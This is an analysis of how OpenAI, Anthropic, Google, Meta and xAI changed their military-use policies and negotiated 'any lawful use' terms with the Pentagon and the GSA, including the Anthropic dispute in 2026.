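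An agency can also have a legitimate reason to want fewer refusals. For example, a unit that protects soldiers from nerve gas has little use for a model that will not discuss it. But a general instruction to refuse less would also cover harmful requests, unless someone wrote down which refusals to keep.

### What OpenAI's wording permits

OpenAI published some of the contract's wording in its statement. Under that wording, the Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. OpenAI's three red lines are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The published wording covers all three subjects but is narrower than the red lines in some places.

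OpenAI's contract bars the Pentagon from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes its own policy, so a future defence secretary could drop the requirement for some type of weapon. OpenAI says this would not affect the ban, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing. The published wording only partly supports this. It cites the 25 January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but in a sentence about testing them, and the sentence about human control has no date. If the Pentagon loosened its policy, it could argue that the ban had narrowed too, and OpenAI could dispute this.

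OpenAI's other protection is that its models run only in the cloud. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon, so this contract could not permit them. Running only in the cloud is a practical obstacle, since drones often lose their connection in battle, but a weapon that stays connected could in principle take instructions from a model in a data centre.

The original surveillance wording in OpenAI's Pentagon contract prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Axios noted that this left out publicly available information, including data for sale. Anthropic had asked for an explicit ban on collecting such information in bulk, and the Pentagon had refused. On 2 March OpenAI announced additional wording that forbids the Pentagon to "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans and also covers personal data that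 the government buys. The two sides had not formally signed it by the next day, according to sources cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

The addition is an improvement and would probably rule out the search for protesters described above. But the word "intentionally" leaves a gap. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that a model might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. If an analyst asked about a foreign company and the model assembled files on the company's American customers, the Pentagon could say that nobody had intended to watch them. The Pentagon also told OpenAI that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the system without a new agreement.

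OpenAI says it runs and updates its own classifiers, which let it check independently whether the Pentagon has crossed a red line. If they work as described, they give OpenAI a better view than Anthropic has of Claude Gov. It is unclear what happens if a classifier blocks something the Pentagon considers legal. OpenAI could cite its discretion over the safety stack, and the Pentagon could cite the phrase "all lawful purposes". OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he worried about a dispute over what is legal, which "clearly exposes us to some risk".

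### Civilian contracts and political neutrality

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed similar terms for civilian agencies. Its draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contractors to license their AI systems to the government for "any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's discretionary policies. GSA added that suppliers would not have to retrain their models. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) says the rule would have affected the filters and other guardrails that operate while a model is in use. A lab would therefore have lost its usage policy and much of its filtering, and kept only what it had trained into the model.

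Companies objected, and GSA removed the licence and the ban on refusals from its next draft in June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the new draft limited the government to the purposes set out in each contract. This suggests suppliers can win better terms when many of them object together in public.

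The June draft was stricter about political neutrality. An executive order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA's March draft had interpreted these as truthfulness and freedom from "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". The agency issued its final clause at the end of September, effective 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that most of the language about these principles had disappeared. The table compares how the three versions treat a model that fails the government's standard.

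| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to follow the principles | Ensure that the model follows the principles | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective |
| How long the government may suspend use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | As long as it likes |
| What the contractor may owe for removing the model | Reasonable costs | Reasonable costs, up to a cap set for each contract | At most 25% of the affected order |

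Under the final clause, the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agreed that the government should test models for bias but said "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final wording left less room for political abuse than the drafts did, but said an official might still use it to "force the hand of a vendor".

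Neutrality rules could affect a lab's safety work more deeply than an "any lawful use" clause does, because they apply to the model's answers and therefore to its training. Suppose a lab trains its model to warn users when a hiring screen may discriminate against older people. An official may see unsolicited ideology in what the lab considers a safety feature. The lab could remove the warning only from the government's version, but it might remove it for everyone to avoid maintaining two versions. Under both drafts, the government could also keep its tests secret, at least until it penalised a contractor, so a cautious lab might remove more than any official wanted.

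The government nevertheless has a good reason for such rules. Taxpayers of every party pay for a chatbot that answers questions about benefits, so it should not campaign for any one party. Part of the clause also supports safety directly by requiring contractors to tell the government within seven days if a material change weakens a model's safeguards.

The final clause generally takes precedence over a supplier's conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley. A lab selling to civilian agencies therefore has to check each of its usage rules against the clause.

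### Limits in contracts and limits in law

A limit in a contract binds only the parties to it. If OpenAI's contract prohibits a kind of surveillance, the Pentagon can still use another supplier's model for it. The people under surveillance would generally have no right to enforce OpenAI's contract, and might never learn it existed. A law against the same surveillance would apply whichever model the Pentagon used, and courts and congressional committees could help enforce it.

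Contracts are quicker to change than laws. OpenAI announced stronger wording on surveillance three days after the amendment, while Congress would probably have needed months or years to do the same. But OpenAI and the government could weaken the wording just as quickly, and without telling anyone.

The Pentagon's own policies are also easier to set aside than laws. In his January memorandum, Hegseth ordered the department to create a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive requirements that do not come from statutes. He listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles. The board might be able to waive a departmental rule requiring a human to approve lethal force, but not an act of Congress with the same requirement.

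Congress has been considering such limits in the annual defence authorisation bill. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the bill to keep humans in authority over the use of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). By July, a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Committee approval is an early step, and negotiators from the two chambers often drop provisions that only one chamber wants.

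The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill on 8 December, the date on its text. One section concerns standards for autonomous weapons that defend against small drones. Such standards could make those weapons more reliable without requiring a human to approve each shot.

Kelly's provision concerns lethal force, so it would not settle the argument about surveillance. The December text also includes the yearly authorisation for the intelligence agencies, which Congress could use to restrict what they do with Americans' data. Such a restriction would bind the Pentagon even under an "any lawful use" clause, because the prohibited use would no longer be lawful.

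## Whether labs changed their rules when they sought government work

Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each loosened their rules on military use. Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" terms in January 2026, too late to explain these changes. OpenAI and Google changed their rules months before their Pentagon agreements of 2025. Anthropic announced its change together with a new way for intelligence agencies to buy Claude, and Meta made its change after military contractors had begun adapting its model. This timing suggests that the companies changed their rules to allow sales, but the timing would be much the same if they had first changed their minds about military work.

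### The order of events

The table sets each change beside the first government work related to it.

| Date | Change in the company's rules | Related government work | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google rules out AI for weapons | Project Maven, already under way | The contract |
| 10 January 2024 | OpenAI drops its ban on "military and warfare" uses | Cybersecurity project with a Pentagon research agency, already under way; Pentagon agreement in June 2025 | The cybersecurity project; the Pentagon agreement came 17 months after the change |
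| June 2024 | Anthropic lets selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence | Sales to US intelligence agencies through Amazon | Announced together |
| November 2024 | Meta opens its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors | Contractors such as Lockheed Martin already adapting Llama | The contractors' work |
| February 2025 | Google drops its list of AI applications it will not pursue | Pentagon agreement in July 2025 | The rule change, by five months |
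| By January 2026 | Anthropic's Pentagon terms allow offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection | Pentagon use of Claude Gov from March 2025 | Unknown |

A company that bans military work normally has to lift the ban before signing a military contract, whatever its reason for lifting it, so a rule change that comes before a contract is weak evidence of motive. The wording of the changes and the reasons the companies gave are more informative.

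### Google's weapons ban

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to develop software that could detect and classify objects in images, and gave Google an 18-month contract to work on it. In April 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the next month (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Google then said it would not renew the contract.

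The AI principles Google published in June 2018 limited its military business but did not end it. Their list of "AI applications we will not pursue" included weapons, other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury ...", and "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". But Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) points out that Google and Amazon signed cloud contracts with the Israeli government and military several years later.

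Google dropped the list in February 2025. *Responsible AI*, the blog post announcing the change, cites "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argues that democracies should lead. It also says that AI has become a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. Google still promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to check whether the benefits of a project "substantially outweigh potential risks".

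Google's February 2025 principles leave much more to managers' judgement than the earlier ones did. If the Pentagon had asked Google in 2019 to build targeting software for a missile, an engineer could have pointed to a rule against it. Under the new principles, the engineer would have to argue that the risks were too large, and a manager who thought the missile would shorten a war could reasonably disagree.

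Google's point about general-purpose technology is true, but it does not explain why Google needed to remove its weapons ban. The 2018 principles already allowed the company to sell the Pentagon a chatbot for paperwork or cyber defence. Google's post does not mention weapons. The company may have wanted to avoid arguments over which battlefield uses "directly facilitate" injury, or it may have decided that helping to build weapons for a democracy was acceptable.

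### OpenAI and the word "military"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm", and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The rewritten policy prohibited users from harming themselves or others and kept a ban on developing or using weapons, but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI did not announce the change; The Intercept revealed it in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

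OpenAI first explained that it wanted a clearer document with easily remembered principles. A spokesperson later added that the company wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission". OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and it told Verdict that the old ban did not make clear whether such work was allowed.

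This explanation is believable, because a ban on "military" uses could easily be read to cover a harmless project that the military pays for. But OpenAI could have added an exception for cyber defence. Instead it removed the whole ban, which had also covered battlefield planning, intelligence and logistics. Lucy Suchman, a scholar of AI and a campaigner against autonomous weapons, told The Intercept that the new wording might let OpenAI support military operations as long as it did not directly develop weapons. The spokesperson declined to say whether the rule against harm covered all military use.

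Palazzolo wrote in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, within days of the change, that it could let OpenAI into a lucrative defence market. OpenAI mentioned national security customers, so this market was likely at least part of the reason for the change. The old ban may also have had little practical effect. The Intercept found signs that military staff were already using ChatGPT for paperwork, and reported that OpenAI had earlier been unwilling to say whether it would enforce the ban.

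### Exceptions at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic and Meta kept their general bans and made exceptions for chosen governments. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited using Claude for "battlefield management applications" or to design or use weapons, and it contained no exception for governments.

Anthropic's archive holds two versions of its next policy, both marked as effective from 6 June 2024. One, *Usage Policy* (2024), says that the company may sign contracts with some governments that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities". The other lacks this sentence. Anthropic presumably added it, since the 2023 policy has nothing like it and a later policy keeps it. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), which announced the coming rewrite in May, said the aim was to make clear which uses were allowed.

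The same month the policy took effect, Anthropic announced that intelligence agencies could get Claude through Amazon and that it had written exceptions for selected agencies. The exceptions let those agencies use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis", such as fighting human trafficking or giving early warning of military action so that diplomats could try to prevent it. Bans on weapons, censorship, disinformation and "malicious cyber operations" stayed in place. The exceptions applied only to models that Anthropic had placed at the second level of its safety scale.

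Anthropic announced the exceptions and the sales channel together, so it plainly loosened its rules partly to serve these customers. The exceptions are narrow, which suggests that it also cared about how they would use its models. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* lists what the company considers before making an exception, including whether the model suits the task, what safeguards exist, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency faces. A lab that wanted only revenue would have little reason to ask about oversight. But Anthropic applies these tests itself, so outsiders cannot tell how often a customer fails them.

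Anthropic later loosened its rules. In November 2024 it began offering Claude to defence agencies through Palantir, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024) reported that Claude would help them prepare for operations in urgent situations. That sounds broader than analysing foreign intelligence. By January 2026, the terms for the Pentagon's suppliers also allowed offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A reader of Anthropic's 2024 announcement would probably not have expected this, though the company might say that lawful military hacking was never "malicious". Anthropic kept its two red lines throughout, even as it offered the Pentagon further concessions on other uses.

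Meta makes the open-weight Llama models, which others can run on their own computers. Its policy for Llama 3 prohibited uses related to "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In November 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that US defence and security agencies and their contractors could use Llama anyway. He wrote that American open models should prevail over those "from China and elsewhere".

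Lockheed Martin had already built Llama into its in-house AI tools, and Scale AI, in which Meta had invested, was already adapting it for planning operations and finding adversaries' weak points. Either Meta had privately given these contractors permission, or it had not enforced its ban against them.

Assaad (2024) noted in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* that Meta's decision to grant this access seemed to contradict its own policy, and that it came three days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used Llama. Meta could not easily stop those researchers, since anyone can copy an open model, but it could show that US forces benefited too.

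Meta kept its general ban on military use. The ban is still in the 2025 Llama 4 policy, according to the copy in the software licence database ScanCode LicenseDB, but government agencies can ask Meta for permission to go beyond the policy. Meta therefore seems to have decided that some armed forces deserved an exception, rather than that military use in general was harmless.

### Competition, China and other explanations

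Commercial competition fits the sequence of events fairly well. OpenAI moved first, and the other three companies followed within thirteen months. Once one lab accepts military customers, a rival that refuses them loses sales, and its refusal prevents less harm because those customers can buy from the first lab. Google came close to this argument when it wrote that it would consider whether a project relied on "general purpose, widely-available technology".

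Immediate revenue is a poor explanation for the rule changes at Google and Meta. Google's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, about 0.06 per cent of Alphabet's yearly revenue. Meta gave Llama away, so it had little to gain in licence fees. Fortune (2024) argued that Clegg was mainly promoting Meta's version of open-source AI as the right one. Meta would benefit if government contractors built their products around Llama, and Google may have hoped for larger contracts later, especially for its cloud business.

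Clegg's post mentions rivalry with China explicitly, and Google's alludes to it. OpenAI and Anthropic did not give it as a reason for their changes in 2024. The United States and China were already competing over AI in 2018, when Google tightened its rules, so the rivalry alone cannot explain why a company loosened its rules when it did. It may have become a more persuasive reason as AI became more useful to armies. It is also a convenient reason, because it lets a company present a commercial opportunity as a public duty.

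None of the four companies gave the war in Ukraine as a reason. Russia's full-scale invasion came in February 2022, almost two years before OpenAI's change and three years before Google's. The war may well have made engineers and managers more sympathetic to defence work, but this influence would have been slow and left few traces in public statements.

Most of the rule changes came before Donald Trump returned to office, so the change of administration cannot explain them. OpenAI and Anthropic acted while Joe Biden was president, and Meta made its announcement just before the November 2024 election. Only Google acted later, about two weeks after Trump's inauguration. It may have wanted to please the new government, or the timing may have followed the usual schedule of its yearly report on responsible AI, which it published in the same post as the new principles.

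Better models probably did more than politics to change the labs' rules. Maven needed software to recognise objects in drone footage, whereas a 2024 chatbot could summarise reports, write code and help veterans with forms. A blanket ban therefore blocked more harmless uses than before, and lifting it was worth more money, so labs had both an honest and a commercial reason to revise their rules. This explains the end of OpenAI's blanket ban better than the end of Google's specific ban on weapons and surveillance, because better models did not make those uses less dangerous.

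### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Some companies have also restricted military customers. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance. Microsoft opened a review and told its staff on 25 September that it had "ceased and disabled" some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

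Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, explained the decision to employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He said Microsoft's terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so the company was enforcing an existing rule. The reviewers did not open the customer's files, to protect its privacy. They checked Microsoft's own accounts, emails and other business records, and what they found about storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services supported parts of the Guardian's story.

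Microsoft runs the data centres, so it can see how much storage a customer uses and can switch the service off. Anthropic can do neither with Claude Gov. Even Microsoft acted only after journalists found sources with information Microsoft did not have. Enforcing a usage policy may therefore depend heavily on leaks.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia credit employees with helping to force both Microsoft's decision and Google's exit from Maven. Microsoft's employees had campaigned against the Israeli contracts for many months, and Smith addressed his explanation to them, so the pressure probably helped. But staff protests do not always succeed. In 2018, some Microsoft employees asked the company not to bid for a large Pentagon cloud contract, but it went ahead and won the contract in October 2019.

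Microsoft probably lost little by ending the services, since it cut off one unit of a foreign military and kept its other cybersecurity work for Israel. The unit apparently moved its data out within days of the Guardian's story and planned to use Amazon instead, according to the Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The case shows that a large technology company will sometimes enforce a limit against a military customer. It is much weaker evidence that the company would do so against the Pentagon, which buys more and can retaliate in more ways.

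### What AI professionals think of military work

The best-known survey of AI professionals' views on military work suggests that opinion was already divided in 2020, so a lab that loosened its rules was not necessarily putting customers ahead of its staff. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies between March and May of that year, and 160 responded. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports the results, and its title quotes two of the answers.

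Of the 140 people who answered the survey's question about working on an AI project funded by a Department of Defense grant or contract, 38 per cent felt positive, nearly 40 per cent felt neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. They liked the prospect of interesting research and of doing good, and worried most about how the department would use the results. They were more willing to work on humanitarian projects than on battlefield ones. The battlefield example was an augmented-reality headset for soldiers, so the answers are weak evidence of attitudes to autonomous weapons.

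Only 4 per cent of the people contacted responded. If 23 per cent of respondents were negative, but people with negative views were half as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be about 37 per cent. Aiken and colleagues found no clear difference in response when they removed references to defence from the invitation, which makes a large error of this kind less likely but does not rule it out. They called their results a first step rather than definitive.

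*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They overwhelmingly opposed fellow researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were less opposed to other military applications. They had little trust in national militaries to develop and use AI in the public interest. The two surveys are compatible, since a researcher can be willing to improve the Pentagon's translation software and still refuse to help build a weapon that chooses its own targets.

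CSET later compared its survey with the one in *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* and concluded that most technology professionals in both were willing to work on Pentagon projects, though their views again varied with how the work would be used. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a newer survey on AI and national security from the Institute for Security and Technology, found that 96 per cent of respondents wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. That result concerns how governments should use AI, so it does not update the older findings on who would accept military work.

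The surveys from 2020 and 2021 predate ChatGPT and the labs' Pentagon agreements, and did not sample the staff of today's frontier labs as a group. Still, they make it less likely that OpenAI's managers overrode nearly all their researchers by allowing some military work in 2024. They offer much less support for Google's decision to drop its ban on weapons.

### How internal documents could reveal a lab's motives

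A lab may loosen a rule because it wants revenue, because its managers have changed their minds, or both. Suppose a sales team asks whether the lab could lift its ban on military work. The safety team reviews the ban and sincerely concludes that most of the banned uses are harmless, so the managers lift it. Nobody has acted against their beliefs, but the lab would not have reviewed the ban that year without a potential customer.

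In some cases, internal documents could show whether a lab changed its rules because its views had changed or because it wanted revenue. Emails in which safety researchers proposed the change before anyone had spoken to a government customer would be good evidence that views had changed. Sales forecasts in the papers managers read before deciding, or draft wording that followed a customer's requests, would suggest that the lab wanted revenue. At OpenAI, the most useful document might be a rejected draft that made an exception only for cyber defence, if one exists, because the reasons for rejecting it would show what else the company wanted to permit.

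Documents about a single decision would still not show how money can gradually change a lab's rules. If sales teams keep asking for reviews of restrictions that cost the lab business, and nobody asks for reviews of permissions that might be too generous, the rules will tend to loosen even if every review is honest. To detect this, an outsider would need a list of every rule the lab considered changing over several years, including those it left unchanged, and a record of who asked for each review.

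## How four labs answered the same demand in 2026

By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted all four labs to allow every lawful use of their models. xAI and OpenAI agreed in February, Google agreed in April, and Anthropic refused. Outsiders seldom see the documents behind a lab's decision, but Anthropic's lawsuit made public much of what the company and the Pentagon told each other before they fell out.

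### From the first talks to the ultimatum

The talks with Anthropic began in fall 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. According to the undisputed facts set out by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

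From 4 December to 4 March, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, exchanged emails and draft contract wording. Amodei wrote in January that the limits reflected what Anthropic knew about how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing how the Pentagon conducts operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

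Meanwhile, Anthropic and the Pentagon argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars". Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that a senior official threatened in mid-February to end the relationship.

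The same official complained that an Anthropic executive had implied disapproval when asking Palantir about the American military's use of Claude in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The military had used Claude through Palantir. Anthropic denied having discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners beyond routine technical matters. The same episode appears to have come up in court, where neither side disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the government acted, that Anthropic did not object to that use.

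Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

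In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called these threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. The Pentagon could hardly ban Claude and compel Anthropic to provide it at the same time. An official could still hold both views, since a military may rely on a supplier it distrusts.

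The Pentagon sent new contract wording shortly before the deadline. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the wording, presented as a compromise, made "virtually no progress" because it came with legal language that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will. On 26 February, Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted that he would never let a "radical left, woke company" dictate how the military fights, and ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

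Talks continued after Hegseth formally signed the designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft, saying "I think we are very close here." They never reached an agreement, but the email suggests that the remaining disagreement over wording was smaller than the public statements implied.

### The reasons each side gave

Amodei's two objections were of different kinds. His objection to fully autonomous weapons could disappear as models improve. He supported partially autonomous weapons like those in use in Ukraine, and wrote that fully autonomous ones might also prove critical to national defence. But he objected that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person, and that the necessary oversight did not exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability, and the Pentagon had not accepted.

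The objection to surveillance would grow stronger as models improved. Amodei was concerned that AI can combine records the government legally buys into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale", and a better model would do this more thoroughly. Anthropic's position could therefore change only if Congress restricted the practice or the company changed its mind about it.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied, in a post reproduced by Zeale, that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it was asking only to use Claude for lawful purposes.

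Pentagon officials had a reasonable argument against accepting the two limits, even if the Pentagon wanted neither use. They told Axios that both categories had a lot of grey area, and that the military could not negotiate each case with Anthropic or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking an application. For example, a system that shoots down incoming missiles may have to fire before anyone can approve each shot. The Pentagon might consider it an ordinary defensive weapon, while a supplier might consider it an autonomous one.

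Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits for such cases, but this may have made matters worse. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer with two minutes to respond to an attack would have to ask a company for permission. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, but Michael's worry about the phone call is easy to understand.

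The two sides also meant different things by "mass surveillance." Officials said it was illegal, but Amodei's objections covered practices that were still legal, so a promise to obey the law did not give Anthropic what it wanted. Banning those practices would have required the Pentagon to give up something Congress allows, and Hegseth thought no supplier should be able to demand that.

### OpenAI's agreement of 27 February

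Until then OpenAI's models had worked only on the Pentagon's unclassified systems. Early that week the Pentagon was pressing OpenAI to move faster, but one source said the two were "not close to getting a deal", according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). They reached a deal on 27 February, hours after Trump's announcement.

Sam Altman described the terms to OpenAI's staff that afternoon. According to a source at the meeting and a written summary, both cited in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026), he said the government would let OpenAI run its own safety stack and write its red lines into the contract. If a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply. Staff also heard that the hardest issue for the company's leaders had been surveillance of people abroad, though the leaders accepted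 that national security officers need it.

OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's standard of "all lawful purposes", but with its own limits and technical controls. Altman later explained why OpenAI had reached a deal when Anthropic had not, saying, "I think Anthropic may have wanted more operational control than we did". One of OpenAI's national security officials told staff the reason was that Amodei had offended the Pentagon's leaders, partly through his blog posts. OpenAI said publicly that it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal.

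Amodei gave an explanation less flattering to OpenAI in an internal memo that The Information published on 4 March. He called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about it "straight up lies". He thought the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had held to its red lines. Both chief executives had an obvious interest in having their own accounts believed.

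Altman's explanation fits the complaint about phone calls, but it doesn't fit the practical control each company had once its model was running, because OpenAI's own filters may give it more than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The Pentagon seems to have found a supplier's filters easier to accept than a supplier's rules. It may also have expected OpenAI to use its filters sparingly.

OpenAI also had a stronger bargaining position than Anthropic. The Pentagon had just chosen to drop the supplier it relied on most for classified work, and it badly needed a replacement. That may help explain why OpenAI got the 2 March amendment on personal data the government buys, days after the Pentagon had refused Anthropic a similar ban.

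Alongside the amendment, OpenAI announced that the Pentagon planned a working group of AI labs, cloud companies and its own officials to discuss privacy and the security problems that new models raise. Labs might use the group to raise objections without a public fight, but the announcement gives the group no power over contracts.

OpenAI still criticised its customer, the Pentagon. It had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab and to try to settle with Anthropic. According to Axios, Altman called the blacklisting of Anthropic "a very bad decision" and said he hoped the Pentagon would reverse it. This is some evidence of independence, though criticising the treatment of a rival is easier than refusing a use the customer wants.

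### The agreements with xAI and Google

xAI signed first. By 23 February it had agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems under the "all lawful use" standard, as a defence official confirmed to Axios. xAI did not comment, and it is not known to have asked for any limits on surveillance or weapons. It was also more willing than its rivals to help build weapons. Axios reported that xAI was the only frontier lab bidding in the Pentagon's contest for autonomous drone software, apart from OpenAI's limited bid to translate voice commands into digital instructions.

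Google had entered what seems to be the same contest, worth $100 million, but withdrew in February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The Pentagon still signed a classified agreement with Google two months later. Officials apparently objected much more to Anthropic's attempt to restrict how the Pentagon used a product it already had than to Google's decision not to build one.

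Google's agreement was an amendment to its existing contract. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported that the two sides signed it at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, and that it gives the Pentagon access through an API, which lets its own software use the model.

The full terms of Google's deal with the Pentagon are classified. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, citing The Information, reported that the deal allows the models to be used for "any lawful government purpose". The two sides reportedly agreed that the models were not meant for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but Google got no veto. It is unclear whether the oversight condition applies to surveillance as well as weapons. If it does, the Pentagon could argue that the wording permits mass surveillance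 as long as a person supervises it.

Google said it was proud to be part of a "broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The consortium has since grown. A headline collected in Feedbagel's *xAI's Grok AI Model Approved for Use in Pentagon Classified Systems* lists classified agreements with seven companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, but not Anthropic.

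### Whether dependence predicts the answers

The table compares the labs. Its revenue shares assume that the Pentagon pays the full ceiling of each 2025 agreement over two years, which is more than it had committed to spend.

| | Pentagon agreement as a share of revenue | Owner's other government business | Public position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 3.1% (with X, 2025) | SpaceX earned about $3.7 billion from US agencies in 2025 | No public comment; told officials it accepted all lawful use | Agreement by 23 February; no known limits |
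| OpenAI | 1% (June 2025 rate) | No parent company | Three red lines | Agreement on 27 February for all lawful purposes, with written limits and its own safety stack; amended on 2 March |
| Anthropic | 0.3% (rate for January to June 2026) | No parent company | Two red lines | No agreement; the government ended its contracts and designated it a supply chain risk |
| Google | 0.03% (Alphabet, 2024) | Cloud services for agencies; revenue not published | Supports national security work | Agreement on 27 April for any lawful government purpose; reported wording on surveillance and weapons, no veto |

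Direct revenue does not explain the labs' answers. Google had the smallest share of revenue at stake and accepted, while Anthropic had ten times Google's share and refused. All four shares were so small that losing the contract would have been a minor setback for any lab.

The owners' other business explains a little more about why the labs answered differently. xAI, which accepted first and apparently without conditions, belongs to a group that earns a fifth of its revenue from American agencies. Google's cloud business also sells to the government. But OpenAI and Anthropic gave different answers even though neither has a parent company with contracts to protect.

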